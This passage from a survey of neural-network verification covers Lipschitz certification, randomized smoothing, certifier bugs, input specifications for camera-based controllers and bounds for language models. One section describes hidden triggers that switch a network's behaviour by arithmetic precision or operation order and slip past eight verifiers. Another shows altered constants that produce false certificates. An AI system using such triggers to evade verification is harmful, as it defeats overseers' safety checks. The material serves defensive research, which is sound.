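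### Adding a reject class

Leino and colleagues build this requirement into the network as an extra score for the reject class, ⊥. If j is the predicted class, yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ bounds that score's Lipschitz constant, the extra score is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all classes i other than j.

The score y⊥ is the highest score a rival class could reach anywhere in the ball, plus the most that the predicted class could lose there. The network abstains if y⊥ is the highest score. Suppose the class scores are 4.0, 3.2 and 1.0, and each has a Lipschitz constant K of 1. At ε = 0.3, y⊥ is 3.8 and the network answers. At ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 4.2 and it abstains. Bounding the margin directly can be tighter. If the vector of all scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin can fall by at most √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The predicted class leads by 0.8, so the network could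 safely answer at ε = 0.5 too.

During training, ⊥ is never the correct label, so the network is penalized whenever it abstains and learns to produce larger margins on the training images.

If the network uses ε/2 in the formula, it meets the reject-class version of global robustness at ε. The proof doesn't require searching over pairs of inputs, so it can be applied to far larger networks than verifiers that compare two copies of a network can handle. However, those verifiers can analyse networks that weren't designed for certification. The reject-class construction would also be valid on such networks, but it would abstain on nearly every input.

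Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some other classifier gives the same answers and can certify them all with its global constant. A single global constant can therefore be enough, even though a network can be steep in one place and flat in another. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. Their networks reached a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, a record in 2021.

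A weaker guarantee can reduce rejections. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) certifies that the set of the k highest-scoring classes stays the same, so the network can answer even when it can't separate two similar classes.

### LipNeXt and current results

For years, researchers applied this method mostly to small networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scale it to two billion parameters.

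LipNeXt couldn't use a standard transformer, because attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. It also avoids convolutions, the usual way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, assuming that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split between the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

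The table shows the best LipNeXt results for each dataset. The CIFAR networks were also trained on images from a generative model. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.282 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
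| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 0.141 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 0.424 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 0.141 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 8 points higher than that of the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. At radius 0.141, it is only half a point higher than that of an earlier network trained with extra images, which LipNeXt didn't use on ImageNet. Increasing the network from one to two billion parameters added about one point at either radius.

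These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.141 lets one colour value change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can move by only about two thirds of a step. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with results for ℓ∞ balls, where every value may change by the full ε at once.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing certifies a network without controlling its layers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the strongest methods for ℓ2 changes.

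The system makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It classifies every copy and picks the most common class, usually from a small first batch. From a fresh, larger batch, it then estimates how often that class wins. Because this is only a sample, it computes a lower limit p on the true probability, chosen so that the limit is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If p is above 1/2, the system returns the class with

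certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

and otherwise it abstains. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 for p = 0.8 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

Brau and colleagues explain the formula as another Lipschitz certificate. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹ of the winning probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network. The winning class stays the same until its probability falls to 1/2, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. At p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹ starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the input has to move at least 1.16 before the class can change. The certificate applies to the majority vote, so the deployed system has to use that vote as its answer.

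Smoothing works with any classifier, including transformers. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, it so far seems to scale to larger datasets and models than verifiers and other exact methods do, and to reach higher certified accuracy.

The main drawback is that each input needs many runs. *RRISE* (2026) cites a standard setup with up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that tens or hundreds of thousands of copies are also usual for vision-language models. Using fewer copies lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

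Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. At that rate, a camera system that certifies 36,000 images an hour could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour. They also say that a lower error rate requires many more copies. But when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts the error limit from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. The computation that smoothing needs in the first place is therefore a bigger obstacle than the extra computation needed to lower the error rate.

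Some researchers reduce the computation by stopping sampling once the votes are clear enough, or by accepting marginal guarantees, which limit errors only on average over inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and much higher certified accuracy. Such a certificate would also need a bound on the approximation error to be as rigorous as one from sampling.

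### When the radius is too small or the answer is wrong

All these methods return a result for every input, but the result may be a radius too small to use. A system that abstains in such cases needs a fallback, and an attacker can force it to abstain by pushing an input close enough to a decision boundary.

Certified accuracy doesn't account for such forced rejections. An attack of size ε can reduce an input's Lipschitz certificate by up to ε, so the original input needs a certified radius of 2ε to guarantee that the system still accepts its answer after the attack. For an attack of size 0.141 on CIFAR-10, the relevant figure for LipNeXt is therefore its certified accuracy at 0.282, which is 68.6%, rather than the 81.7% at 0.141.

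A certified answer can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports how many test images were certified and how many of those the network classified correctly. The last column of the table follows from these two figures.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong among certified |
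|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, the network would abstain on more than half of the images, and more than a fifth of its certified answers would still be wrong. The certificate filters out some errors, since 42% of all the network's answers are wrong, but a user who takes "certified" to mean "correct" would be misled.

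These shares come from test images, so sampling error and distribution shift affect them just as they affect a pass rate from seed verification. The formula for the radius holds for any input, but nobody can know in advance how often it will give a useful result on new data. A deployed system can count its own rejections without labels, but it needs labels to count its certified errors.

### Faults in certifier code

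A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the published code for the reject-class networks of Leino and colleagues.

The most dramatic flaw comes from a tiny constant that the code adds at one step to avoid dividing by zero. This constant makes the code underestimate L when a network's weights are small enough. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

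Another fault made the code certify, at any radius, any input whose scores are all equal, although it lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the network can search for such an input. The last fault came from rounding, which made the code compute L as 0 for extremely small weights and certify every input.

The design was also flawed, because the code used the power method, which approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so its bound is safe however early it stops. This method repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. After n steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then the 2ⁿ-th root of that. For the first layer of the toy network, the bounds after zero to three steps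 are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, while the true norm is 1.41.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a formal specification. On the same networks, its certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points lower than that of the original code. Computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, but this happens only once, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

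### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Even a correct certifier may prove a result that doesn't hold for the deployed network, because most proofs ignore the network's rounding. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this effect into a hidden trigger. They added neurons that detect the precision or order of an MNIST network's calculations and can switch its behaviour. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

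Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepZ and β-CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the precision trigger and the hardest of three order triggers. DeepZ accounts for rounding only to ensure that its bounds contain the exact real-number result, which may differ from what the deployed network computes. The hardest order trigger never activated in the eight environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it. They expect that a verifier can be sound for deployed networks only if it makes strong assumptions, such as a known and fixed order of operations.

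These attacks require someone to tamper with the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines networks that nobody had altered. For the three image networks in the table above, rounding made some certificates false, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

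Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect in the last layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The search may have missed other false certificates, so these counts are minimums.

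A larger L can't fix this, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. The margin must exceed the two effects combined. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the search had refuted, takes milliseconds per input, and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, but the program is unverified Python and handles only fully connected networks. LipNeXt has a different architecture and trains with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant depends on that arithmetic.

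## How can the set of realistic inputs be defined?

A proof completed before deployment requires a definition of the realistic inputs, unless it covers every possible array of pixel values. Certifying inputs as they arrive doesn't require this definition. The set of all arrays is easy to write down but consists almost entirely of noise, while the set of meaningful images has no formal description. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, for an aircraft that steers by camera, somebody would have to define every array of pixels that looks like a runway.

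A proof over all possible inputs, like VHAGaR's, covers the meaningful images without defining them, but it may fail because of inputs that never occur. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that starting verification from the whole pixel domain always produces counterexamples. Experts reject these counterexamples, such as images without textures, because no camera would record anything like them.

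A narrower set of inputs can fix this, but a proof may still fail because of unrealistic images left in the set. Leaving out realistic images is more dangerous, because the proof may then succeed without covering everything the camera records.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define realistic inputs through the world that produces them. Their specification starts with a state space S, which contains every situation that matters. An observation process g then gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of inputs that a sensor could record there. The realistic inputs are

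{x : x is in g(s) for some state s in S}.

The state also determines the correct output. If a network estimates how far a camera is from the centre of the road, that distance is part of the state. A verifier can therefore bound the network's error, while local robustness only shows that an output is stable.

The case study is an idealised straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera's height is fixed, and only its sideways offset (about two metres in either direction) and viewing angle (up to 60° in either direction) vary. To compute a pixel, the camera model follows a straight line from the pixel through the focal point and takes the brightness of whatever the line hits: 0 for sky, 0.3 for road, 0.7 for the centre line and 1 for a side line. The network has to estimate the offset and the angle from the resulting 32 × 32 image.

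Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, divides the two-dimensional state space into tiles. For each tile, it computes a box that contains every image the camera could take from those positions, and an ordinary verifier then bounds the network's output on that box. If a tile covers offsets from 10 to 10.5 and the network's estimates on the box lie between 9.8 and 10.9, the error is at most 0.9, the larger of 10.9 − 10 and 10.5 − 9.8. The largest bound over all tiles limits the error for every image in the specification. The number of tiles depends on the number of state variables, so a camera with more pixels doesn't need more tiles, although each tile may take longer to check. Yang and Rinard report that they proved good accuracy across the vast majority of the state space.

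Because the road is artificial, the camera formula describes it exactly, so there is no gap between the formula and the road to measure. On a real road, the formula would omit shadows, worn paint, other vehicles and many other details.

Several recent papers use explicit models of this kind. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound. It models uncertainty as geometric changes to the image instead of separate changes to each pixel, and proves that the method is sound. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) represents the camera as a neural network and calculates its weights from the geometry of the camera and the object instead of learning them from data. This gives certified bounds on the error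 of a camera's estimated pose (its position and orientation) relative to a known flat target. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies pose estimates over all six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation.

A formula that calculates camera images from the scene's geometry introduces no training error, but writing it requires knowing that geometry. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists the lack of such a formula for complex scenes as one of two fundamental obstacles to verifying controllers that use cameras. Its method instead learns the mapping from states to images.

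### A learned camera for a taxiing aircraft

The best-known study with a learned camera is by Katz and colleagues. Their controller must keep a Cessna on a runway while it taxis at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane. A network takes the image from a wing-mounted camera and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

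*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how Katz and colleagues reduced colour camera images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels to make verification manageable. Even so, tiling the resulting 128-dimensional input domain with cubes of side 0.2 would take about 3 × 10^89 cubes.

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator takes four numbers: p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables let it produce different images for the same p and θ, and are meant to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The training data were 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch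 of runway. Most verifiers can't handle the first generator's architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.

They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command, so a proof has to cover only a four-dimensional box. The MNIST generator of Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues takes 100 random numbers, and a 100-dimensional space is too large to cover with small boxes.

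The verification divides the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, a modified version of DeepZ with branch and bound finds the smallest and largest steering command over all positions in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft could reach at the next time step. Following these steps from cell to cell shows which starting cells might lead off the runway. The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of images that the generator can produce along the way.

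The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line. The controller provably keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it, if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably because it has too little time to turn. If the heading error starts within 10° of zero, the aircraft provably reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

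In the two image-generator benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, each query covers only a small part of what a generator can produce, while the taxiing study covers its generator's output for every position on the runway.

### What the generator leaves out

The taxiing proof doesn't cover images that the generator can't produce. To measure how much is missing, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image to each training image, in straight-line (ℓ2) distance, that the generator can produce for the same position. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black, or to changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of their range.

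For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. They also tested a simple ReLU generator trained directly against the discriminator. It mostly produced views between the dashes of the centre line, and its distances were clearly larger. A proof based on that generator could have succeeded without covering a common view of the runway.

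This measurement uses the images that the generator was trained on, all from one stretch of one simulated runway, so it doesn't cover other weather or times of day. A short distance also doesn't guarantee safety, because a small change to a generated image could be an adversarial example. A verifier could address this by also checking a ball around every generated image, with a radius at least as large as the measured distances. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with added noise to future work.

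They also adjusted the specification after the initial verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. They limited both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. According to their distance measure, this did little harm. But the latent variables have no defined physical meaning, so it's hard to tell which runway conditions the smaller square excludes.

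### Latent variables with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes this box easier to interpret. Each latent variable in its image model is a physical quantity with a known range, such as the lighting, so a box of latent values is a range of physical conditions. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent variables adjust its appearance. The model learns from simulated images labeled with the state and the rendering conditions.

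On taxiing images not used in training, a model of this kind had a root-mean-square error per pixel of 0.032. The generator that Katz and colleagues verified, which is about the same size, had an error of 0.041.

In Akinwande and colleagues' main test, a car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, and a network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image. The starting states form a grid of 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of *Scalable Surrogate Verification*, which introduced the benchmark. Structural similarity measures how well an image model reproduces the structure of unseen frames, and identical images score 1.

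| Image model | Structural similarity | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Physical latent variables, colour | 0.823 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The only complete result is for the image model whose output least resembles the camera's images. Akinwande and colleagues note that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the driving scene but lose its structure. Their own model produces images much closer to the camera's, but they had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 unresolved cells. The greyscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, and they estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600.

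For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the attention network that the car originally used to estimate distance, because it is hard for verifiers to bound. Their smaller convolutional network has an average error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for an attention network of the original size. They could verify the attention network too, but in about ten GPU-hours they proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the convolutional one.

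Both fidelity measures are averages over simulated frames, so a model can score well on them and still be unable to produce some rare but dangerous view. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces.

### Defining a class by its activation pattern

A state space can define the realistic images of a runway or a road, but nobody has a list of variables that generates every handwritten 1. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) therefore examine the neurons of the trained network, and observe that images of the same class tend to switch the same ones on and off, even when their pixels are very different.

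One of their MNIST examples shows why balls around training images can't define the set of realistic inputs. A test image of a 1 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5294 from the closest training image of a 1, so a ball around that training image would need at least that radius to include the test image. But an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 lies only 0.2 from the training image. The larger ball contains this adversarial example, so no verifier can prove that the network classifies every input in the ball as a 1.

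To learn a neural activation pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run all the training images of a 1 through the network and count how often each neuron is on. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. All other neurons can be on or off. An input follows the pattern if every neuron with a requirement meets it.

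The pattern defines a region containing all inputs in the domain that follow it, even those far from any known image. In the toy network from the first section, the pattern "second ReLU on" defines the half of the square where x₁ is greater than x₂. That half contains both "low" and "high" inputs, so this pattern couldn't define either class. A learned pattern is therefore only a candidate until a verifier proves that every input that follows it gets the right class. This is easier to prove than a property of the whole domain because the pattern already fixes the mode of many ReLUs.

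Geng and colleagues completed this proof for the digit 1, using the verifier Marabou on a competition network with four layers of 256 neurons. The table shows how the choice of threshold affects the pattern.

| Share of training images that must agree on a neuron | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
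| 99% | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower threshold adds requirements, so fewer images follow the pattern. The pattern at 100% includes nearly every 1, but it is too broad to verify. Even among inputs within 0.2 of one example, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong classes. Geng and colleagues completed a proof for the pattern at 99%, which includes 84% of the test images of a 1, while balls around the training images include none of those test images.

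Of the 10,000 test images, 7,815 follow the 99% pattern of their own digit, and 24 follow the pattern of another digit. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow more than one of the ten digits' patterns.

In 2024, Geng and colleagues enlarged the regions by dropping the requirement on one neuron at a time and restoring it only if the verifier could no longer prove the property. For the digit 1, this reduced the number of required neurons from 745 to 491, and 98.6% of the test images of a 1 then followed the pattern. The paper gives 70% for the original pattern, rather than the 84% reported in 2023, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. They estimate that the region for the digit 4 became a billion times larger, but in 784 dimensions, widening each pixel's range by 2.7% has the same effect.

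### What activation patterns miss

The share of test images that follow a pattern measures how many realistic inputs the pattern leaves out, at least for data like the test set, but not how many unrealistic inputs it includes. An image of pure noise could also follow the pattern.

The specification also risks being circular, because it comes from the network it is supposed to check. Suppose an attacker alters an 8 until the network classifies it as a 1. If the altered image also follows the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues attacked VGG-19, a large image classifier, and found that the patterns they estimated rejected every adversarial example. But they used standard attacks, which are designed to change the predicted class but not to match an activation pattern. The patterns are also unproved, because VGG-19 is too large for their verifier.

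Checking whether a new image follows a pattern takes a single run of the network, so a system could do it for every input. Unlike a certified radius, a match doesn't protect against small changes. A tiny alteration may switch one required neuron and move the image out of the region the proof covers.

Patterns can also be combined with balls, so that the verifier checks only the inputs in a ball that follow the pattern. The 2023 paper tested this on seven MNIST images with known counterexamples. Using the 99% patterns, Marabou proved six of them robust at a radius of 0.3. The counterexamples still exist but fall outside what was proved, so the network itself is no more robust. To benefit from the proof, a system would have to reject every input that doesn't follow the pattern, including about a fifth of ordinary test images at this threshold.

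The results on colour photographs are weaker. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues took seven images with known counterexamples and used looser balls with a radius of 0.12. With 90% patterns, they verified three of the seven, and for each image they ruled out only one of the nine wrong classes.

### Training a network to recognise a property

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of requirement, for a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point for a car to drive to. A natural requirement is that the network should never direct the car to the far left when the road bends to the right, but "the road bends to the right" is hard to define in terms of pixels.

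Their solution is to let people label example images as showing a right-hand bend or not, and to train a small classifier on these labels. The classifier's inputs are the values of the neurons in one of the driving network's last layers, not the pixels. The verifier then checks whether any combination of these values makes the classifier output "right-hand bend" while the driving network suggests the far left. If none does, the requirement holds for every image that the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend. This check involves only the layers after the chosen one, so the verifier can ignore most of a very large network.

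The verifier still needs bounds on the neurons' values. Bounds computed from all pixel arrays are safe but may be too loose. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the values that occurred on the training images, which came from a section of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on these images, the proof assumes that they always stay within that range. The ranges of individual neurons were often not enough, so the researchers also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. While the car drives, a monitor has to warn when an image produces values or differences outside the recorded ranges, because the proof doesn't apply to that image.

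Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests the far left in a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

A monitor can't detect mistakes by the classifier. If an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and say the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, but they report no measured value. This can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If 10% of all images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 2% of those, γ is only 0.2%, but the proof leaves out 2% of the images that the requirement is about. Estimating either figure requires labelled images from the roads where the car will drive.

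Some properties could not be learned this way. For example, a classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the driving network's last layers no longer contained this information because the network's output didn't depend on it. If so, they expect that more data or an adversarial attack could produce an actual counterexample, an image with a vehicle in the next lane for which the network outputs an unsafe path.

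## What would full input coverage mean for language models?

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, different prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so in principle somebody could run the model on every prompt. At a million prompts per second, running every three-token prompt would take about four years, and running every four-token prompt would take about 200,000 years.

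The set of possible images is also enormous, but a small change in brightness rarely changes what an image shows. Prompts have no equally simple measure of distance. Changing "can" to "cannot" in a question replaces one token and reverses the meaning, while translating the question into French replaces nearly every token and keeps the meaning. So it's unclear which prompts should count as neighbours of a seed. As with images, requiring a filter to give the same verdict on any two neighbours would be too strict. If neighbours were prompts that differ in one token, the filter would have to give the same verdict on all prompts of the same length, because a series of single-token changes can turn any one of them into any other.

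The required output is hard to define too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, found no single definition of safety that fits all contexts, and says formal verification often can't handle semantic properties because they usually have no formula. In practice, researchers use a program, such as a filter for forbidden strings or a classifier trained on toxic text, to classify outputs as harmful. Any guarantee then applies to the program's classifications, which may differ from a person's.

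Most language models also choose each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes. The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses, so even a claim about a single prompt has to be about probabilities.

### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

Researchers have proved results about every possible prompt for some very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head, the component that determines how much each number influences the output. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

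There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy but takes about 10^14 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because four was the longest length at which they could check every input.

To find shorter proofs, they studied how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest number in the sequence dominates. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

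One proof uses this structure to replace each sequence with simpler ones that keep its largest and last numbers and use at most one other number from it. For example, the simpler versions of [60, 5, 17, 23] include [60, 5, 5, 23] and [60, 17, 17, 23]. Because attention computes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model that is right on all the simpler versions is also right on the original. Many sequences share the same simpler versions, so there are far fewer cases to check.

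| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the model's matrices, with basic error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence, and it still guarantees the right answer on 95.3% of the domain. The most approximate proof in the table guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the models get nearly all 16.8 million right. With better error bounds, a similar proof guarantees the right answer on 61%.

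The approximations fail because their worst-case errors add up. One part of the attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and each matrix has a simple approximation with a small error. In practice, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another. But without an explanation of why they don't, a proof has to assume the worst combination, whose error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no such short explanation.

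A proof can be short even when it covers an enormous number of inputs. The number of steps in the 95.3% proof grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers and sequences of 1,000, that comes to about 10^20 steps, which is feasible. But the proof depends on the model having one attention head and the task having a known right answer for every input, and neither is true of a chatbot.

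Until recently, researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of recurring features. The proof tracks the error of this representation from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by the layer's Lipschitz constant and adds an error of its own. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within single layers but too loose for the whole model. Even a successful proof of this kind would bound only the model's average error on its training data, a much smaller set than all prompts.

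Another approach is to change the model until a solver can check it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first verified small circuits, the parts of a network that perform one task, such as choosing the right closing bracket. Somani then took a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, removed one type of layer and replaced attention heads with short programs. After these changes, a circuit for closing quotation marks passed with only three connections, but the bracket task needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The proofs apply only to the rebuilt model and to narrow tasks.

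*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the seed-based approach. It certifies that an explanation of how attention works on one input still holds in a bounded neighbourhood of that input.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

For models of a practical size, researchers have proved bounds one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The verifier always extends the most probable unfinished response, and a program decides whether each finished response is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 15%. The remaining 25% could be acceptable or unacceptable, so the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 60% and 85%. These bounds are certain and get tighter as the search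 continues.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 90%, and safe otherwise. In the example, the prompt is already provably risky. The team tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. On prompts meant to provoke toxic text, BEAVER proved 142 safe and 54 risky for Qwen3-4B, but one safe and 281 risky for Gemma-3-12B. The other prompts remained undecided. "Safe" is a weak label, since a safe prompt may still produce a toxic response one time in ten. The experiment limited responses to 32 tokens, and longer responses create more branches to explore.

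Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger set so that they could extend their results beyond single prompts, using the same kind of sampling bound that applies to seeds. In the privacy task, the prompt contains a person's name, and the model may reveal an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the larger set are risky for each of the five models.

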